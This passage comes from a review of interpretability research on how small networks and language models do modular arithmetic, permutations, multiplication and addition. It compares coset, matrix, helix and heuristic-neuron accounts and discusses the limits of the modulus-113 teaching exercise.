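| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | About 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

All of these fit the coset account, which requires the two contributions to cancel and uses pairs of neurons to form absolute values.

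Stander and colleagues found no matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the neurons, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also argued that cosets explain most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The matrix algorithm therefore scores a candidate answer c by the number of objects that c and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. For each of those objects, c and the right answer share a coset. The score is always one less than the number of shared cosets, so no fit to the logits can distinguish the two explanations.

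The interventions are also weaker evidence than they look. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also preserved perfect accuracy in He and colleagues' modulus-23 network, which has no cosets to use because 23 is prime.

### Corners that account for both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure behind both accounts. For permutations of four objects, the structure is the set of four corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation of the corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, and the matrix of that movement represents the permutation. Five objects work the same way, with five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The matrices only rearrange the corners, and Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set.

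Each neuron has a corner and a fixed direction for each input. A permutation's matrix sends the corner to one of the five corners, and the neuron's weight for that permutation is how far the resulting corner lies along the direction. The weight has only five possible values, and the 24 permutations that send the corner to the same place share a value. The weights are therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. They are also weighted sums of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of weights with both properties has this form.

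They could then write down what the ReLU layer computes. There is one neuron for each ordered pair of corners, b and b′, which makes 25 for five objects, and together they give the candidate z a score of

−Σ (b · M b′) · ReLU(d · (b − b′)),

where d is the fixed direction and M is the matrix of the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ for inputs x and y. (The formula comes from relabelling the corners, which is allowed because the matrices only rearrange them.) When z is the right answer, M is the identity. The product b · M b′ is then large only where b and b′ are the same corner, and there the ReLU term is zero. For a wrong answer, M moves some corners, so large products can meet positive ReLU terms, and the minus sign turns them into a lower score.

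The result depends on the inputs only through M, so every pair of inputs produces the same list of scores in a different order. One pair is therefore enough to test an ideal network of this kind.

Wu and colleagues used this to hold their explanation to the short-proof standard that Yip and colleagues later applied to addition. Their program builds the ideal network that the explanation describes and measures the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. Where the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

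Wu and colleagues ran the corner-based proof on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that every network was fully accurate. The corner-based proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. A similar proof that they built from the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

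When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did not follow the explanation. In some, the direction varied from neuron to neuron, and the loss was higher and the weights larger. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Excluding both kinds left 55 networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, although all 100 pass the earlier tests for representations and for cosets.

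| Account | Evidence in its favour | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Two representations explain 84.8% of the logits; the network survives removal of the rest | Leaves open how ReLU multiplies matrices; does not predict weights that are constant on cosets |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | Over 99% of neurons show concentration on cosets; interventions on 128 networks agree | Does not fix the values of the weights or explain why each neuron uses a single representation; yields no accuracy guarantee |
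| Corners (Wu and colleagues) | Guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks | Does not describe about half of the networks |

The corner account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the standard representation needs at least 5 corners and the other needs at least 10, so a complete set of neurons has 25 members for the first and 100 for the second. Neither earlier account had predicted the difference.

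A failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a bound involves choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic about the cosets. Their control experiment is a better argument against relying on interventions. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account was false, and the results went in the same direction.

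A good fit and a passed ablation can therefore support more than one explanation. Two mechanisms can produce the same logits, as the matrix and coset accounts do exactly for the standard representation. An ablation shows that the network needs a component, but rival explanations often involve the same component and differ on how the network uses it. To choose between them, a researcher has to find a measurement for which they predict different results, such as whether a neuron's weights are constant within a coset, and check that an explanation fails the test on a network where it is known to be wrong.

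### Multiplication in the right order

Poor fits can also mislead. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embedding concentrated on a few frequencies for addition, but used all of them about equally for multiplication, with a bias towards cosines. This suggested that multiplication needs a different, less orderly method.

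Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the disorder comes from the basis and not from the network. The powers of 3 modulo 7 illustrate the idea. They are 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5, after which they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so each can be labelled by its exponent, called its discrete logarithm. To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents 4 and 5 add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the same as 20 modulo 7.

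A network could therefore multiply by placing the numbers around a circle in order of their exponents and adding their angles. The table shows the cosine of frequency 1 on such a circle.

| Order of the numbers | Values of the wave |
|---|---|
| By exponent: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| By size: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 |

The values form one smooth cycle when listed in exponent order, but not when listed by size. This wave and its matching sine, both set to 0 at the number 0, together have exactly a third of their strength at each of the three ordinary frequencies modulo 7. For every prime modulus, a single exponent frequency spreads evenly over all the ordinary ones, which follows from a classical result about Gauss sums. An embedding with a few exponent frequencies would therefore look just as Furuta and colleagues described.

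The cosine bias may have a similar origin. The exponents of n and p − n differ by (p − 1)/2, which is half a turn at frequency 1 and a whole number of turns at any even frequency. A wave of even exponent frequency therefore has the same value at n and p − n, so it contains only cosines in the ordinary basis, while a wave of odd exponent frequency contains only sines. A bias towards cosines would follow if even exponent frequencies dominated in the networks of Furuta and colleagues.

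Nguyen trained the transformer of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, with the same training settings and 30% of the 12,544 pairs. The network memorised the training examples by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then measured the network in both orders, using 3 as the base of the exponents.

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Exponent order |
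|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | None | 4 (2, 8, 47 and 56) |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variance at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The contrast is large enough that the choice of basis clearly matters. Nguyen found the same concentrated spectrum for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies for each. Nguyen also notes that Darshil Doshi and others had earlier derived weights for multiplication that contain the discrete logarithm, but they worked with networks of squaring neurons and did not connect the result to the spectra of trained transformers.

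Furuta and colleagues had found a hint of this when they froze parts of a network that had already grokked one operation and trained the remaining parts on another. Embeddings from addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But the attention and MLP layers from either operation sped up learning of the other when the training set was small. They suggested that the two operations need different representations and might share an algorithm. The discrete-logarithm account predicts this pattern, because only the embedding and output weights depend on the order of the numbers.

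The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is thinner. Nguyen infers the scoring formula by analogy with addition and reports neither ablations nor a fit of the formula to the logits. The result held in only about 80% of the seeds at modulus 113, leaving the other networks undescribed. A spectrum also cannot show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both use waves.

Of the four key frequencies, 2, 8 and 56 are even, so at each of them n and 113 − n occupy the same position. Only frequency 47 can distinguish the two, so removing it would test the account. If the account is right, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and nearly every wrong answer should be 113 − c, where c is the right answer. There would be no reason to expect that particular error from a network that multiplied in some other way.

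The account also works only when every multiplication can be reversed. Nguyen leaves out zero because no power of 3 is zero modulo 113. With a composite modulus, other nonzero numbers cause the same problem. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2, so no labelling by exponents can cover the whole table. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Fourier account to operations that cannot always be reversed.

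## How language models add

The modulus-113 network learned one task from a table of examples, whereas a language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text, and the sums in that text do not wrap around. Researchers have found waves and circles inside language models like those in the small network, along with many neurons that follow narrow rules. They disagree about whether the two findings describe the same method.

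### Addition without a modulus

On a dial with 113 positions, 112 and 0 are neighbours. In ordinary addition they are far apart, so a model has to compute how large the answer is. A wave cannot provide this on its own because it repeats. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers can show that 15 + 93 ends in 8, but it gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score.

If the model has the last digit of a sum, a rough estimate of the size is enough. For example, if the last digit is 8 and the estimate places the sum between 104 and 112, the sum must be 108.

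Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the sum's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine this digit. For example, 108 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and 8 is the only digit with both properties.

How a model splits text into tokens also changes the task. GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for each number up to 520, and Meta's Llama 3 models have one for each number up to 999. These models can give the whole answer in one step, as the modulus-113 network does. Others, such as Qwen3, write an answer one digit at a time from the left, so they must work out the carry into each digit before writing the digits to its right.

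### Fast waves for the last digit, slow waves for the size

The clearest early evidence that language models use waves to add came from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The questions were worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of the held-out sums right.

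To see how the answer develops, they applied the output matrix to the model's internal state after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the predicted answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one. They then did the same with each layer's output alone. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Most MLP layers also favoured numbers close to 108.

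A Fourier transform over the possible answers showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. At whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five steps, so it also depends only on the last digit. The MLP layers also produced strong slow waves, with periods of up to 520. Adding the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered either the slow waves or the fast ones out of the layers' outputs. They put the boundary at a period of about 10.4, so the waves that track the last digit counted as fast. Accuracy without filtering was 99.74%.

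| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Attention layers | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The model's mistakes fit this division of labour. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, it usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

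Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size and the attention layers mainly find the last digit. (One sentence of the paper swaps the roles of fast and slow waves.) The evidence is strong for size but more mixed for the last digit. Removing the fast waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points when done only in the attention layers, by under 2 when done only in the MLP layers, and by 73 when done in both. The MLP layers must therefore carry enough information about the last digit to make up for much of what the attention layers lose.

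The waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy, showed no strong fast waves, and often gave answers that were off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached 53.95% from random weights, but it reached 100% for all five seeds when it used the pretrained model's number embeddings, held fixed.

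This differs from the modulus-113 network, which develops its waves by training on addition. A likely reason is that size is useless in modular addition but gets a model close to the answer in ordinary addition. The random seed largely decides the key frequencies in the small networks, whereas the embeddings of many pretrained models share the periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, presumably because people write numbers in base 10.

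Zhou and colleagues also tested models without further training, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-2 showed similar fast waves, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. So were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those of Google's PaLM-2. The weights of these last three models are private, and their errors are weak evidence of waves, since anyone who forgets a carry in written addition makes the same kind of error.

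### Numbers on a helix

Some language models use circles to represent things that repeat. Joshua Engels and others found that the days of the week lie on a circle inside a model, where a step from Sunday leads back to Monday. Building on that work, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed that models represent ordinary numbers with a shape that combines circles with a straight line.

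"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

A circle that moves steadily along a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four circles and one line, and model the internal state for a number a as

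state(a) ≈ C · B(a),

where B(a) contains a itself and the values cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. These are nine numbers, and the matrix C, which they fit by regression, places them in the model's much larger internal space. The line is needed to tell 8 from 108, which share a position on all four circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 359 showed strong high-frequency waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because that wave was also strong and because the number system is decimal. The period-2 wave disappeared when they included one more number, and they treat the Fourier analysis as preliminary.

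The main evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers ran a model on one sum, such as 20 + 31, and replaced its state for the first number with the helix formula's value for another number, such as 45. If the formula captures the information the model uses, the logit of 76, the answer to 45 + 31, should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of sums and compared it with the rise from patching in the model's real state for the new number, and with the rise from patching in only the nine strongest principal components of that state. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and for five other tasks.

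| Task | Real state | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the real state, more than a general method with the same number of dimensions. Circles without the line recovered 82%, and a polynomial with nine terms recovered 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result does not come from the formula's flexibility alone. Removing the helix's dimensions from the state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. But the helix did worse than principal components on three of the six tasks, so the model probably stores something else about numbers.

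### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm, rotating the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b. They traced this through its 28 layers:

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
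4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b described the state at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

Tracing the heads also helps reconcile this account with that of Zhou and colleagues, who credit attention with computing the last digit. Five of the important heads in GPT-J write the helix for a + b directly to the output, but they get it from earlier MLPs. An attention layer can therefore favour numbers ending in 8 without having calculated the 8. GPT-2-XL may work the same way, but the filtering experiment cannot show this because it measures what each layer writes, not where the information came from.

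The third step remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. They cite the appearance of a helix for a + b as evidence that the method is a clock, but the pizza algorithm would also produce waves of a + b.

The pizza algorithm has a more serious weakness here than in the modulus-59 networks, because two numbers can be exactly opposite on a circle with an even period. When the last digits of a and b differ by 5, as in 12 + 47, this happens on both the period-10 and period-2 circles. An uncorrected pizza algorithm would then have only the period-5 circle for the last digit, which cannot distinguish 59 from 54 or 64. Comparing GPT-J's scores on such pairs and on other pairs would test for this. A corrected version would be harder to rule out, because the period-5 circle has twice the frequency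 of the period-10 circle, the same pairing that Zhong and colleagues found in their pizza network.

GPT-J's mistakes suggest that it uses waves to add. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the model's final scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so the sums 10 above and 10 below the right one also score highly. A general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the lower one the more common mistake. Missed carries do not seem to explain the answers that are 10 too small, because those answers would then be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

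They also suggest why a model would use circles when a line might seem simpler. The states for 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.997), so they tried adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Small errors in position matter much more on a line of 100 numbers than on a circle of period 10, which has only ten positions to tell apart.

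The account fits Llama3.1-8B less well. Patching in the helix for a + b has a weaker effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model likely uses modified algorithms. They suggest the cause could be its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums.

### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons and reached a different description. They studied Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300.

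"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. For addition in Llama3-8B, six attention heads and the MLP layers were enough. Three of the heads serve all four operations, and each copies the first number, the second number or the operator to the last token. Simple classifiers trained on the model's states could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so the MLPs from there on appear to produce it. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to compute the answer.

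Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activation of each of these neurons on a grid of the two inputs, much as students do with the modulus-113 network. Many grids had patterns that a short rule could describe, and the researchers sorted the rules into types.

| Type of rule | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|
| Range | Responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Responds when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
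| Digit pattern | Raises the scores of sums with a 6 in the tens place, such as 164 and 363 |
| Equal numbers | Responds when the two numbers are the same, and raises the score of 0 in subtraction |

Each rule raises the scores of the candidate answers that satisfy it. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but the right answer satisfies many rules at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a general algorithm and memorisation.

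An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule covers. That threshold is hard to meet for a rule that covers a tenth of the prompts, but easy for a rule such as "the first number is even", because a neuron with random responses would reach about 50%. The 91% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers also acknowledge that they defined the rules by what humans could recognise.

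The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered average accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers from 95% to 66%, a larger drop than on other prompts. For each prompt, removing neurons from the rules that apply to it lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that do not. The rules therefore predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

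Nikankin and colleagues also looked at how the rules develop, using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons gradually took on their final rules, and at each checkpoint the neurons that already had theirs accounted on average for 79% of the effect of all rule neurons. Nothing resembled grokking, but the model could already do arithmetic fairly well at the first checkpoint, so the data would not show an earlier change of method.

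### Waves and rules in the same models

The two camps studied some of the same models, though fewer than it appears from the lists. The table gives each model's accuracy on addition where the researchers reported it.

| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Main model, after further training, 99.74% | | |
| GPT-J | Four examples in the prompt | Main model, 80.5% | 23% |
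| Pythia-6.9B | | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | | Version 3.1, 98.0% | Version 3, main model, 97% |
| Llama3-70B | | | 97% |

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both of the last two columns, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested them on numbers up to 99, and Nikankin and colleagues on numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark also added an instruction to the prompt because the models did much better with it. Both groups patched only sums that the model got right, so Nikankin and colleagues describe only the minority of additions that these two models can do in the larger range. Each group did its most detailed work on a model that the other examined only briefly.

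Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The helix describes the whole internal state, while a rule describes one neuron that reads from it. For example, one neuron in layer 17 of Llama3-8B matches the rule that *a* and *b* both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A neuron that adds a wave of period 5 in *a* to the same wave in *b*, both peaking at 2, would behave this way. Range rules correspond to slow waves or the linear part of the helix, and digit patterns correspond to waves of periods 10 and 100.

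How the neurons combine doesn't clearly distinguish language models from the small networks either. Nikankin and colleagues stress that a language model's rules work together in no particular order, each adding a little to the right answer's score. The small networks' neurons also contribute to the scores independently, yet together they follow one short formula.

It is still unclear whether a short formula also covers the rules in a language model. Some rules do not fit the helix. The procedure of Nikankin and colleagues includes remainders after division by 7, 9, 11 and 13, which none of the helix's four periods produces. These remainders may matter mostly for operations other than addition, because any two operations share on average only about half of their important neurons. This would agree with the finding that the helix describes addition and subtraction better than multiplication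 or division. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that some addition neurons in Llama3-8B look unlike any they found in GPT-J.

The evidence supports waves as a large part of how GPT-J adds, but it is less clear for Llama 3. Nikankin and colleagues similarly accept the waves that Zhou and colleagues found, but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism. Applying both methods to the same model, prompts and range of numbers would show how many of the rule neurons the helix predicts.

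### Models that write one digit at a time

The models in these studies give a sum as a single token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Qwen3-4B, which writes each digit as a separate token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, so to get a digit right it has to account for a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from columns it hasn't written yet.

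Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, the quantity is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes the answer's first digit 6, as in 651.

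They suppose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise. Most sums are safe, because noise would have to move 1.51 a long way to change the carry. A sum with Φ = 1.95 is at risk, because a small upward error turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. The chance of such an error is

P = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors gave σ ≈ 0.05. With this value the formula predicts an error about 16% of the time at Φ = 1.95 and almost never at 1.5. The real errors did cluster around whole numbers, and the curve explains 80% of the variation in the error rate.

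To check that the model uses such a quantity, Wen and colleagues shifted its final-layer states from the region for one carry towards the region for the next. The digit it wrote changed accordingly, and states near a boundary needed a smaller shift. They also trained probes, simple models that each read one quantity from the state, to estimate the column sum and Φ. They replaced the model's next digit when it conflicted with both estimates, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%.

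In a variation on this experiment with a stricter rule for disagreement, the correction gave 86.7%. Supplying the true carry instead of the estimate raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The model apparently adds single columns well and loses accuracy when it estimates the carry.

Qwen3-4B therefore typically gets a digit wrong by one, while GPT-J, which does not carry between columns, typically gives answers that are off by 10. The shapes of their representations also differ. On a clock face with ten positions, 9 is next to 0, but in Qwen3-4B's last layer the regions for 0 and 9 are far apart, and the model rarely confuses the two.

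Most of this evidence comes from the last layer of one model, at one position in the answer. It shows the form the result takes but not how earlier layers compute it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a full circuit and that models with multi-digit tokens may mix the carry with other information.

### How much each account explains

No study of a language model comes close to the fit that Nanda and colleagues obtained for the modulus-113 network, although the measures are not directly comparable.

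| Study and model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, modulus-113 network | Replace the logits with five waves | 95% of variance; lower test loss |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Replace the state for a with the helix | 86% of the effect of the real state |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Keep about 1% of neurons and fix the rest at their averages | Right on 80% of prompts |
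| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Also replace the inputs of those neurons with formulas | About 75% of the performance with their real inputs |
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Keep six attention heads and all MLPs for addition | Faithfulness of 0.97 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Predict the rate of carry errors from Φ | 80% of variance |

The fourth row is the nearest equivalent to replacing the small network's tuned neurons with formulas, which hardly changed that network's loss. In GPT-J, the same kind of replacement reduces performance by about a quarter, in addition to the drop that occurs when 99% of the model's neurons stop responding to the input.

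The figure of 0.97 looks better but measures something else. Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit, which gives a score s, and then compute

faithfulness = (s of the circuit − s of nothing) / (s of the full model − s of nothing),

where "nothing" means the model with every component fixed at its average. A circuit can do well on this measure and still answer wrongly. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, s is 0.95. The test also leaves the chosen components running as they normally do, so it shows that they are sufficient without testing any description of them. For the rules themselves, the ablations are the relevant evidence.

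*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers from 0 to 100. It starts from the same kind of circuit, an earlier one called All-for-One, which identifies the parts that the model needs but not what each one does. The researchers therefore worked out the roles of ten components by hand, using 99 sums that the model gets right. Five are attention heads in layers 15 and 16 that transfer information. Nikankin and colleagues also found two of these, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, which in their study copy the second and the first number respectively. This agreement makes this part of the circuit fairly secure, though the calculation in the MLPs is still in dispute.

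In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. One reason is that studies phrase their sums differently. Zhou and colleagues mostly used questions in words, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, used symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same rule neurons work on symbols, text and code. If they do not, an account based on "15 + 93 =" may not hold when a user asks the model to put together 15 and 93.

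## What the exercise teaches and where it misleads

The main reason to teach the modulus-113 network is that the account of it is more complete than any account of addition in a language model. That is partly because the network is unusually easy to study, and a student who doesn't see how much this helps may expect the same steps to work on other networks.

### What a complete answer gives the student

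Nanda reviewed the project within about a year of publishing the paper. He thought its main contribution was to show that reverse engineering is possible, because he had recovered a nontrivial algorithm that he had not guessed in advance and had done nothing in training to encourage. He also thought people often overrate the work and take too much interest in the algorithm itself.

The exercise has a definite end. The student replaces the network's output with a five-wave formula and can measure exactly what the formula misses.

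Wrong explanations of a modular addition network are easy to detect, because checking the formula on a single sum is enough to expose a wrong sign. An explanation of a neuron in a language model is often only a phrase describing the text the neuron responds to, which is much harder to prove wrong.

Students also learn how much the choice of basis matters. In Nguyen's multiplication network, the neurons look disordered when the numbers are plotted in their usual order and regular when they are ordered by discrete logarithm. Disorder in a plot can come from the coordinates rather than the network, and few other examples show this with so little work.

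Practice with ablation probably transfers best to work on language models, because researchers remove, keep and patch components there too. It also teaches students to check that a control removes as much of the signal as the main test does.

Even this explanation is not fully complete. Nanda trained his network for 50,000 epochs but analysed it at epoch 40,000, because a small change that he could not explain occurs around epoch 43,000. The network starts to give significant attention to the equals sign, which it had ignored until then. Some memorisation also survives in the finished network. Its training loss is lower than its test loss, although the five waves alone give the same loss on both sets. The formula describes the main computation very well, but a careful student can find things it leaves out.

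### Help that other networks don't offer

Most students have read that the network uses sines and cosines before they start, and the ARENA notebook introduces the Fourier basis in its first part. A student who expects cosines will find some in almost any network that adds. The clock formula also fits a pizza network fairly well, so a student who fits only that formula could mistake a pizza network for a clock network.

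A teacher can reply that the key frequencies differ from seed to seed, so students can't copy them from the paper, and that an ablation with the wrong frequencies fails. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but the exercise still gives students the idea of looking for waves, which was the difficult step in the original work. Nanda calls his techniques very specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models. Chughtai and colleagues, who extended the work to other groups, call Fourier transforms elegant but specific to this task.

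Students can also run the network on every input, which is impossible with a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. A researcher has to choose a sample, which can miss important behaviour. If a model behaves oddly on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 misses the behaviour about 90% of the time. The standard exercise gives no practice in choosing samples.

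A teacher could restore the difficulty by giving the student only 1,000 of the pairs and testing the resulting formula on the rest. The two-dimensional Fourier transform needs the whole table, so the student would have to fit the waves by regression, as researchers do with language models. The eight coefficients for each frequency would still be easy to estimate from 1,000 pairs.

The network is probably tractable more because it has a single task than because it is small. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe trying to understand small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Even with one hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable. The problem was harder than the team expected, and they eventually turned to language models instead. One explanation they consider is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that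 each neuron takes part in several. In the modulus-113 network, by contrast, most neurons serve a single frequency, and all of them serve one task.

The usual exercise leaves out a harder problem from the same training run, which is to explain the network at epoch 5,000. At that point the same weights hold both a general method and a memorised table. The progress measures separate the two only because the student knows what the general method looks like. Only the general method has a published explanation, and Nanda listed the memorising part among the things he had not interpreted.

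### Casper's case against toy problems

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, has made the broadest criticism of work like this. In 2023 he argued that AI safety researchers spent too much of their effort on toy tasks. He exempted the modular addition paper from some of his complaints because its evidence left little doubt about how the network worked, but he questioned what such a result can show.

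He argued that people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. If a researcher can easily guess the algorithm, the problem did not need a neural network. Success on such problems is little evidence that researchers can do the hard part, which is coming up with the right hypothesis about a mechanism that no person designed. By choosing easy tasks and relying on experts to guess the algorithm, researchers had avoided the step that would have to scale.

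The premise is only partly true here, because simple tasks can have solutions that are hard to guess. A program for addition modulo 113 is easy to write, but it would not place the numbers on five circles as the network does. Nanda was surprised to find ReLU doing much of the multiplication, and other researchers needed several papers to explain how. The gap between task and solution is wider for permutations. A few lines of code can combine two of them, yet researchers have published three accounts of how small networks do it, and the most exact one describes only about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

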